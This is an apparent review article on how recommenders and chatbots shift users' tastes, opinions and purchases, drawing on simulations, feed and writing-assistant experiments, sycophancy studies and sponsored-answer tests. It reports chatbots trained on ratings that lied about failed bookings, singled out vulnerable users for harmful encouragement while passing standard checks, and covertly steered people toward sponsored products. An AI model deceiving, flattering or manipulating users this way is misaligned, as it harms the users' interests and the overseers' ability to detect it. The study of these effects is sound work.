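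| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned more than one step ahead got the most engagement, with recommendations that users would have found worthless before their tastes shifted. The recommender that looked only one step ahead also shifted users' tastes, but less.

Adding the penalty greatly improved the scores in the last two columns, as expected, since the researchers had trained the recommender to raise them. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30 per cent lower than when the recommender planned ahead without the penalty. A company that makes money from engagement would probably not accept such a loss voluntarily.

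Real companies can't look up their users' true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on past clicks to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. A penalised recommender trained with these predictions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users. If this worked with real people, a company could estimate the changes a recommender would cause before releasing it. But the researchers gave their model the rule for how the simulated users' tastes led to clicks. Nobody knows that rule for real people, although moderate errors in it did little harm in the simulation.

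### Would a shorter or longer view help?

Having a system look only a short way ahead, as the toy example suggests, isn't a general solution. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their formal model, a person's preferences are part of the situation that the system's actions can change, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

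One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one he sees at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. A system that plans for two rounds breaks even by showing them to him, and one that plans for three or more comes out ahead, so a short planning horizon protects Bob in this example.

In another example, clickbait gets more clicks immediately but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

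A longer training horizon therefore discourages influence that people come to resent and encourages influence they come to like. It also makes slower influence possible, since a system can't learn a strategy that takes twenty steps if its training only covers five.

OpenAI faced this trade-off in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it after three days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that the company launched it because it had done well in tests with users.

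OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead heavily weight long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people get tired of. But if some people come to depend on constant agreement and remain satisfied with it, weighting long-term satisfaction would reward the model for agreeing with them.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

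In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs and agreeing with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings if they weren't told about it.

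In the therapy conversations, the researchers also tested a case where only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details in the conversation, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish it from the original model. A company that checked only average behaviour would therefore have missed the problem.

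Researchers tried to fix this by having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

Most of these results concern ways to please or deceive people without changing what they want. The users who asked for encouragement to take drugs already wanted to take them, and the travellers believed something false. The closest case to preference shaping involved users who had not decided whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead.

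However, the researchers had designed these users to enjoy the experience and give higher ratings afterwards, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried longer horizons, training became too unstable to produce more harm. Their experiments are good evidence that training on ratings finds people's weak spots, but they provide little evidence on whether it changes people's tastes over months.

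### What companies train on now

Since then, companies have published accounts of real systems with the same basic structure. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company developed 15 versions, each trained partly on conversations with earlier ones. Training scored single replies, so the model never planned a conversation. But before adopting a new version, Meta compared it with the current one on randomly chosen users for seven days.

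Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gain was a 19.4 per cent increase in use among people who used the chatbots at all. Testing versions this way resembles the selection among recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. If one version made people fonder of talking to AI characters within a week, it would do better in the test, even though nobody had trained it to have that effect.

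A simpler explanation is that the chatbots got better. Over the same period, the share of instructions they followed rose from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent, and people may just have preferred a character that behaved as they had asked. Engagement figures can't separate the two explanations, but switching both test groups to the same chatbot after the seven days could. If one version had changed people's tastes, the groups should still differ for a while.

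Recommender systems are also moving towards longer horizons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes work on a Pinterest recommender. Its developers wanted people to keep coming back over the long term. Because that takes a long time to measure, they trained the system on earlier signs of it in people's behaviour. They did this partly because maximising immediate engagement could harm users in the long run. In the toy example, though, the narrow feed is attractive because of the longer horizon.

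The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender trained directly on what users do, and says that these signals "directly reflect real user preferences". Every click in the toy example could reflect a real preference and still be misleading. In round ten the person does like the narrow feed, but only because of the previous nine rounds.

A feedback loop can also change the system more than the person. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback, one model from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and the other from an audience of 90 per cent Republicans. On new survey questions that divide the parties, the two models then gave different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the type of model.

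Real audiences are less divided than that, but an earlier experiment found that Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats Claude. If each company trains on its own users' feedback, people could get answers ever closer to their existing views without changing their minds. In a smaller test, the pair's disagreement fell from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent when both models learned from the whole population's feedback. Pooling feedback would not help if a single model learned to answer Democrats and Republicans differently, as one of the models did on about a fifth of questions when given the user's party.

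People can resist the influence of these loops. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which users can prevent their opinions from drifting by clicking less and less, but they eventually stop consuming the recommended content, including anything they would have enjoyed. This strategy only works for people who notice the drift and mind it.

### Which changes are wrong?

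Suppose the narrow feed consists of chess lessons instead of gossip, and the person finds them dull at first but enjoys them more as they learn. The change now looks like education, but the clicks are the same as before, round by round, so no rule that looks only at clicks can distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues made this point about their formal models in 2024, noting that a different story can make objectionable influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

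Teachers and friends change what people want all the time. Kanwal and Tran (2026) add in *Constructive Alignment* that some institutions do this on purpose, as when schools try to make children value fairness and health services try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences either, so the task is to decide which influence is acceptable.

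Four standards come up repeatedly, and the toy example shows how much their results differ. We can hold the person's tastes fixed at one point in time and score each feed by the clicks it would receive over all ten rounds. After the tenth showing, for example, the person would click on the narrow feed 90 per cent of the time, so by those later tastes it scores 9.0 clicks.

| Standard | Narrow feed | Varied feed | Main objection |
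|---|---|---|---|
| Prior preferences | 4.0 | 5.0 | Leaves no room for learning |
| Later endorsement | 9.0 | 5.0 | The system may have caused the endorsement |
| What would have happened without the system | 4.9 or 5.35 | 5.0 | Nobody can observe it |
| Informed consent | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | People can't foresee the change |

**Prior preferences.** Judging a system by what people wanted before they used it stops it from getting credit for changing what they want. It would also rule out the chess lessons. Someone who already believes in conspiracy theories would keep getting them, which Carroll and colleagues call "lock-in". The standard doesn't reliably prevent change either. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant serves a man's greatest ambition, to be a poet, by persuading him to become one, and he turns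 out to hate it.

**Later endorsement.** Users' later approval doesn't reliably show that a change in their preferences was good. Most people who have learned chess are glad they did, which seems a good reason to approve of the lessons, but Bob is also glad to have discovered the conspiracy theories. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, uses the term "preference laundering" for gradually turning a system's own objectives into its users' preferences. If a system did this well, its users would rate it highly.

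*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, used a stricter version. Its instructions for spotting distorted values were to look for people who regretted a change and blamed the AI for it, for example because they felt "talked into" a moral position. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it misses anyone persuaded so thoroughly that they have no regrets. Waiting a little before asking people about regrets may not help much, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts that persisted for 14 days.

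People's tastes change anyway, so we could object only to changes that the system caused. But it is hard to know how a person's tastes would have changed without the system. If their interest in the narrow topic would have grown by two percentage points a round without it, the narrow feed is worth 4.9 clicks and the varied feed is better, but at three points the narrow feed is worth 5.35 clicks and is the better one. A randomised trial can estimate the average change across many people, but not how one person's tastes would have changed without the system.

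Carroll and colleagues (2022) used random recommendations as a substitute for having no system, but random recommendations are also a kind of feed and have their own effects on people. Life without the system also isn't necessarily a good guide to how someone's preferences should change. Someone with a drinking problem might want an assistant because their preferences won't improve without it.

**Informed consent** distinguishes a chess course, whose students agreed to the change, from a feed that slowly narrows without its users' agreement. Consent probably explains much of why teaching and therapy seem acceptable. It also fits the definition of manipulation in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. Telling people the objective would remove the secrecy.

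When nobody intended a change in users' preferences, the company may not know what to disclose. It could truthfully say "We maximise clicks", but users wouldn't learn from this that they will care more about celebrities within months. People may also ignore a fuller explanation, as participants did with MICA's explanation of its suggestions for customising Word.

Earlier consent can also conflict with what a person wants now. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. If the assistant follows her first instruction, it overrules her current request, but if it follows the second, she can't use it to protect herself from temptation.

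### Combining the standards

Carroll and colleagues also considered a much more cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to having no system. This would protect Bob, whose original self objects, but they admit that often only a system that does nothing will pass. Kanwal and Tran object that a rule like this has little practical use.

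One proposal is that a system should serve people's wellbeing as well as it can without creating too much conflict between their immediate wants and their deeper values, changing their preferences too much, or leaving them too dissatisfied when they look back. This combination matches how people judge each other's influence better than any single standard does. But someone still has to decide how much conflict, change, or dissatisfaction is too much. And people look back with the preferences they have by then, which the system may have changed, so the check on dissatisfaction has the same weakness as later endorsement.

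For changes that nobody intended, the standards are probably better for flagging possible problems than for deciding whether a change is bad, and Carroll and colleagues used theirs for flagging in 2022. Suppose a company finds that some users' tastes have changed a lot, and much more than those of a comparison group. It could show these users what has changed, give them the varied feed for a few weeks and ask which feed they want to keep. The chess learner would choose the lessons, and someone who had drifted into celebrity gossip might choose the varied feed. Bob would choose to go back to his conspiracy theories. Anyone who wants to refuse him needs a reason that doesn't come from his current preferences, such as the fact that the theories are false.

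## How far do AI systems shift opinions and choices in experiments?

Simulated users change their tastes because researchers program them to. To find out whether real people's tastes change too, researchers randomly assign them different suggestions, feeds or chatbot answers and compare their later choices and beliefs. AI systems can easily change a choice in the moment and can shift opinions by a small or moderate amount, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that they change what people want in the long run.

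Suppose a parent uses an AI assistant to write to a school about standardized tests and accepts a suggested sentence that favours them. The assistant has changed her choice of words, but she may not believe what she wrote. If she supports the tests more a few days later than she did before writing, her opinion has changed. If she is campaigning for them a year later, the assistant may have changed what she wants for her child.

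### Choices with a suggestion on the screen

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) asked people whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or sad, then showed them an AI's answer. People changed their minds in 33 per cent of cases when the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3 per cent when it matched. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose traits for men and women with AI recommendations. Their choices became more stereotyped when the recommendations reinforced gender stereotypes and less so when they challenged them.

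People who are unsure how to judge a row of faces may reasonably defer to a machine, so following its answer is weak evidence that their opinion has changed. Their answers when they can't see the machine's are more informative. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered once before seeing the AI's response, and these first answers became more biased when the AI was biased. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a similar carry-over in a simulated medical task, where people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors without it. But the images were unfamiliar, and people may have learned a wrong rule about them without changing any view they cared about.

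### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Most later work on writing assistants builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions steered its suggestions toward arguing that social media is good for some participants' posts and that it is bad for others'.

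Independent judges rated each sentence, and on average the suggestions moved the posts half a standard deviation towards the assistant's side. Some people probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since the effect was largest among those who took less than 160 seconds. But it was still about a third of a standard deviation among people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

Opinions moved less. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people who used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Over the whole scale, each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

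AI assistance can therefore change a person's text more than their views, and readers see only the text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how readers can then misjudge the writer's opinion, even if that opinion never changes.

People's posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If its arguments had persuaded them, their posts should have drifted that way as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly work out what they think from what they have just written, which would explain how a suggestion can change an opinion without convincing anybody. They couldn't confirm this, and new arguments may have played some part.

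Few people noticed the bias. Only 10 per cent of those whose views matched the assistant's slant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those with opposing views. However, the assistant was probably far more one-sided than most commercial ones, since 86 per cent of its complete sentences supported the side it had been instructed to take. The experiment shows what someone could do with such a tool on purpose, and an ordinary assistant with a slight leaning would presumably have less effect.

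Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, using newer models (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those who received suggestions in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone.

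Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less than those of people who received suggestions, so the way the arguments reached people must have mattered as well as their content. About 30 per cent of the people who received suggestions didn't accept any, and their opinions shifted too. They may have argued with the suggestions in their heads, or the suggestions may have made one side of the issue easier to think of.

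The second experiment measured change better because the researchers had asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of participants who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not change.

The researchers warned some of these people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after. Neither reduced the shift. The experiment spread 1,097 people over four topics and several conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the warnings evidently didn't eliminate the shift. This weakens the case for informed consent as a safeguard. People who know that a tool is biased can refuse to use it, but knowing may not protect them if they use it anyway.

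Participants answered all these surveys in the same session as the writing, and nobody asked them again a week later. People often want to seem consistent, so they may have given answers that fitted the essay they had just finished.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Experiments on feeds can run longer because people already use them. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones for three months. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

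These results, published in 2023, don't rule out that ranking affects people's politics, though they looked like good evidence against it at the time. The users had already spent years with the algorithm. If it had changed their opinions early on and the changes had lasted, switching it off would not have revealed them.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching feeds in both directions with 4,965 American users of X. Some already used the ranked "For you" feed, and others had chosen the "Following" feed, which showed posts in chronological order. The researchers paid them to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and similar people who stayed on the same one.

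| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four differences in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second was. Across all the questions on policy and current news, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved them by a statistically insignificant 0.02.

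A small sample doesn't explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. About three times as many people started with the algorithm as without it, so the estimate for switching it off is more precise than the estimate for switching it on. Its margin of error runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal as large as the original shift.

The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed them more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations, and some people began to follow conservative activists. They would have kept seeing posts from those accounts even with the algorithm turned off. The researchers calculated that after seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's time-ordered feeds would be 9 percentage points higher. Users control which accounts they follow,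 but by influencing those choices, the algorithm also changed the feed that people would switch to if they wanted to avoid it.

The two columns describe different people, so they don't fully test whether switching the algorithm off undoes the effect of switching it on. Those who started on the time-ordered feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who choose their own feed might still react differently to losing it. No participant had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off again. People answered the final survey while still using their assigned feed, so the opinions in the first column might have faded afterwards.

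The shifts occurred mostly among Republicans and Independents, and neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed. A summary by the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks. That is possible, but the experiment gives no evidence that political identities would eventually change.

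### Moving hostile posts up or down

Hostility towards the other party did change in an experiment that targeted it directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party, and software moved these posts up for some people and down for others.

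Northeastern University reports that people who saw more hostile posts became an average of two points cooler toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), while people who saw fewer became two points warmer. One of the researchers says that users basically couldn't notice that the posts had been reordered.

The two-point change is small, but Piccardi and colleagues produced it in ten days without adding or removing any posts. The result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding on hostility, because X's own algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to have this effect. Their experiment shows that a company could lower or raise hostility a little by changing the order of posts.

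### Twenty minutes of slanted videos

The best-known worry about recommendations is that YouTube radicalizes people by leading them to ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments that showed 8,883 people real videos in a copy of YouTube's interface.

In three of the experiments, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, they saw four recommendations. The balanced version recommended two videos on the same side as the last one and two on the other, while the slanted version recommended three on the same side. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers compared people's opinions with those they had given about a week earlier.

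Slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose but hardly moved their opinions. The share of chosen videos that were liberal rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Two opinion shifts were statistically significant, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage, and they measured 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger shift is equivalent to a fifth of the people moving one step on every five-point question.

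These null results are more convincing than most because the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and did detect the effect of the first video on people with moderate views. In the fourth experiment, which showed people fixed sequences of videos, sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same.

The slanted and balanced versions weren't very different, though. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points means that the slant changed the side of only about one video for every two to four people. Such a small change was unlikely to change many minds. The result also counts against the popular theory, because people given one-sided recommendations still watched a fairly mixed set of videos. However, the recommendations weren't based on people's own viewing histories, and personalized ones might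 have held their attention better.

### Flattering answers

Chatbots can shift opinions by telling people what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 leading models did this. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

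Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how this approval affects people. In the first two, people imagined being in a dispute and read one reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

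| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| "In the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to apologize or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

A one-point shift on a seven-point scale is large for one conversation about a real event. After flattery, half of people's letters to the other person in the dispute contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three quarters of the other letters.

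But there was no neutral group. The chatbot that told people they were wrong may have made them doubt themselves as much as the flattering one reassured them, so we can't tell from the figures how far flattery alone moved anyone. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. A group that thought about the conflict for a few minutes without a chatbot would have been a useful comparison.

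Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made people trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement, much as the warnings failed with the writing assistants. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and people who think they have received neutral advice have little reason to ask anyone else.

### Attachment and long-term use

Cheng and colleagues' paper offers indirect evidence that flattery "promotes dependence", as its title claims. People who received flattering replies rated them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and said they were more inclined to return to the same adviser with similar questions. They stated this intention just after a single exchange. Finding out whether people depend on a chatbot would mean following them for months, to see whether they stop consulting friends or can't decide without it.

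In the five-day Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, people grew closer to the chatbot. This could be the start of an attachment or the ordinary trust people develop in anything that works. All three groups had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether talking to one displaced anything else in their lives.

*Who's in Charge?* gives some idea of how often people hand over their judgement altogether in real conversations with AI assistants. It looked for conversations in which an assistant might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. Severe cases were more common when people discussed their relationships, and users tended to rate the more worrying conversations more highly.

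With hundreds of millions of users, even a rate that low could affect many people. But conversation logs don't include a comparison group. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a message to their partner and sends it unchanged might otherwise have followed a friend's advice just as closely. The logs also end when the user closes the window, so they seldom show whether they later changed their mind.

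### How long do the changes last?

There is less evidence for longer-lasting changes. Nearly all these experiments found that people behaved differently while using the system, whether they were judging faces, writing posts or choosing videos. There is also good evidence that opinions changed, but most of it comes from surveys taken within minutes of using the system or while people were still using the feed.

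Short conversations with an AI can have lasting effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found that the shifts were still there after 14 days. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. That effect may last longer than the effect of a slanted suggestion in the middle of a sentence, because the AI gave people evidence against a false belief rather than a nudge they never noticed.

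Changing what someone believes is also different from changing what they want, and none of these experiments shows that an AI system made someone want a different career, spend their free time differently or care about different things a year later. The closest evidence is that X's users followed new accounts, because that changes what they see every day. The experiment didn't measure whether they came to want more politics in their lives.

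### What the null results rule out

A 23-minute session can't detect slow effects, and people who worry about feeds often make this objection to short trials. If a feed shifted opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a week, no experiment would detect the change after the first week, but the shifts would total about half a standard deviation after a year if they kept adding up. They might not add up, because people get used to what they see, forget it and hear other opinions.

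Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their video experiments can't rule out effects that take months or years, or that occur in only a small number of susceptible people. But they note that in comparable experiments published in the same journal, people saw the material for a median of only 101 seconds, and many such experiments did change opinions. They also cite a longer study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards more balanced news changed what people watched but didn't detectably change their attitudes. Together with the three-month Meta study, this evidence makes a large, general effect of ranking on political opinions unlikely, at least for people who already use these platforms. A slow effect is still possible, but the fact that the trials were short isn't evidence that one exists.

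Another reply is that effects too small to detect can matter across a whole population. Suppose a feed changes the share of people who answer yes to a question by one percentage point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group, nearly eight times as many as took part in the whole X experiment. Yet one per cent of 100 million users is a million people, which could decide a close election. The same arithmetic applies to anything that reaches 100 million people, including television news, so it doesn't show that feeds are especially powerful.

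Randomized trials can also miss effects that spread between people. If a feed makes some users angrier and those users argue with friends in the comparison group, both groups change and the difference between them shrinks. Video makers also respond to ranking by producing more of whatever it favours, which changes the videos available to everyone. Liu and colleagues held the set of available videos nearly fixed.

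Platforms could settle some of this by giving a random share of new users a time-ordered feed from the day they join, keeping them on it for a year, and comparing their opinions and interests with everyone else's. This would measure the effect of switching the algorithm on, which the Meta study couldn't do, and would last long enough to detect a slow change. If platforms also did this for whole towns instead of scattered individuals, the comparison would include much of the effect that people pass on to their neighbours.

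## What changes when the system's owner gains from steering users?

In the menu experiments, nobody earned more when a participant picked "Cider" instead of another drink, so a bad prediction was just a mistake. But an assistant's owner may earn commission on some hotels or charge advertisers for clicks, so it can profit from recommendations that suit users less well. In experiments, chatbots instructed to promote certain products changed many people's choices, and most people didn't notice. Companies that run ads in the large assistants say they keep the ads separate from the answers, but outsiders can't easily check this. The law was mostly written for other kinds of manipulation.

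### The same techniques with a different aim

Suppose a travel assistant finds two hotels that suit a traveller equally well. The Garden costs $120 and pays the assistant's owner 5 per cent commission, or $6. The Plaza costs $150 and pays 20 per cent, or $30. Suppose also that 100 travellers each book one of the two. When the Garden is listed first, 20 of them book the Plaza and the owner earns $1,080. When the Plaza is listed first, 40 book it and the owner earns $1,560. The owner gains $480 by changing the order, and the 20 travellers who switched pay $600 more in total.

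The other techniques for adapting a menu can serve an owner in the same way.

| Technique | Used for the user | Used for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The most-used command goes first | The most profitable hotel goes first |
| Prominence | The likely choice takes on a colour | "Accept" is bright and "Decline" is grey |
| Defaults | A form remembers the person's address | The box for a paid extra starts out ticked |
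| Hiding | Rarely used commands go in a longer menu | The cancel button is four screens away |

The menu researchers' measure of accuracy can't detect this. A shortlist with both hotels contains the one the traveller needs, so it counts as accurate whichever hotel comes first.

Personalization makes steering harder to detect. If everybody gets the same screen, a journalist can expose a hidden cancel button with one screenshot. If every traveller gets a different list, the Plaza may be at the top because of the commission or because this traveller usually books expensive hotels. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in a way that shows the difficulty. For the same person in the same situation, it is:

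- influence = chance of recommending the product with the commercial intervention − chance without it

If the Plaza tops 30 per cent of lists with the intervention and would top 20 per cent without it, the influence is 10 percentage points. An auditor would need about 290 lists of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and only the owner can produce the lists without the intervention.

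### Manipulative screens

"Dark patterns" are interface designs that mislead or pressure people into choices against their own interests. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service. More aggressive versions got even more people to sign up but, unlike the subtle ones, made people angry. *SusBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents fall for dark patterns on websites, notes that less educated people were more susceptible.

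These designs worked without any information about the individual. A system with data on which users tend to accept defaults, and which give up when cancelling takes too long, could show each of them a different design. If its training rewarded sign-ups, it could do this without anyone intending it.

### Sponsored recommendations in a chat

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports the most informative experiments on sponsored answers. Each of 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a book in early 2026 from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The software randomly picked a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and people who weren't steered would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time.

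The last column of the table shows how many of the books that people named as promoted really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
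| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Order had little effect in this experiment. Most of the influence came from what the chatbots wrote. They praised nearly all the sponsored books, but praise did not predict whether people chose them. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbots added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. This is like hiding a command in a longer menu, since the alternatives are still there but people have little reason to look at them. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the link to people's choices is a correlation.

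The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect, though given the standard errors, they could have reduced it by up to about 12 percentage points. Even that would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page. The comparison is also limited because the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. The labels didn't change how the chatbot argued, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

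Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, which the researchers take as evidence that the chatbot had really convinced them. But only 30 to 39 per cent of people in each group kept the book. People who cared so little about their choice may have been easy to steer, and someone choosing a mortgage might resist more.

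The chatbots in this experiment were instructed to persuade, but weaker instructions can also work. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models in which most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. It then tests ways for users to protect themselves on 12 models. The best one, a short request for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, on average, in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

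This is encouraging because a table puts the prices side by side. But people have to suspect a problem before they ask for one, and the operator could tell the model to leave out the cheaper flight. A table also helps less with books or therapists, where there is no single number to compare.

Owners may be able to add advertising without making answers noticeably worse. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2 per cent. Qiu and Mei cite studies in which people often missed ads embedded in answers and found those answers at least as helpful as answers without ads.

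### Which assistants carry advertising

The systems companies have publicly described are much more restrained. The table combines Qiu and Mei's survey of official documentation from May 2026 with later reports.

| Assistant | Advertising | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers for Free and Go users | Product listings and checkout |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, chosen using the whole conversation | Checkout |
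| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, inside the summary | Shopping ads |
| Google's Gemini app | Planned | No sponsored listings documented |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement, but chats can affect ads elsewhere on Meta | Shopping mode |
| Perplexity | Advertisers can't pay to appear in related products | Direct purchase |
| Claude | None, and Anthropic promises to keep it that way | No unsolicited product placements |

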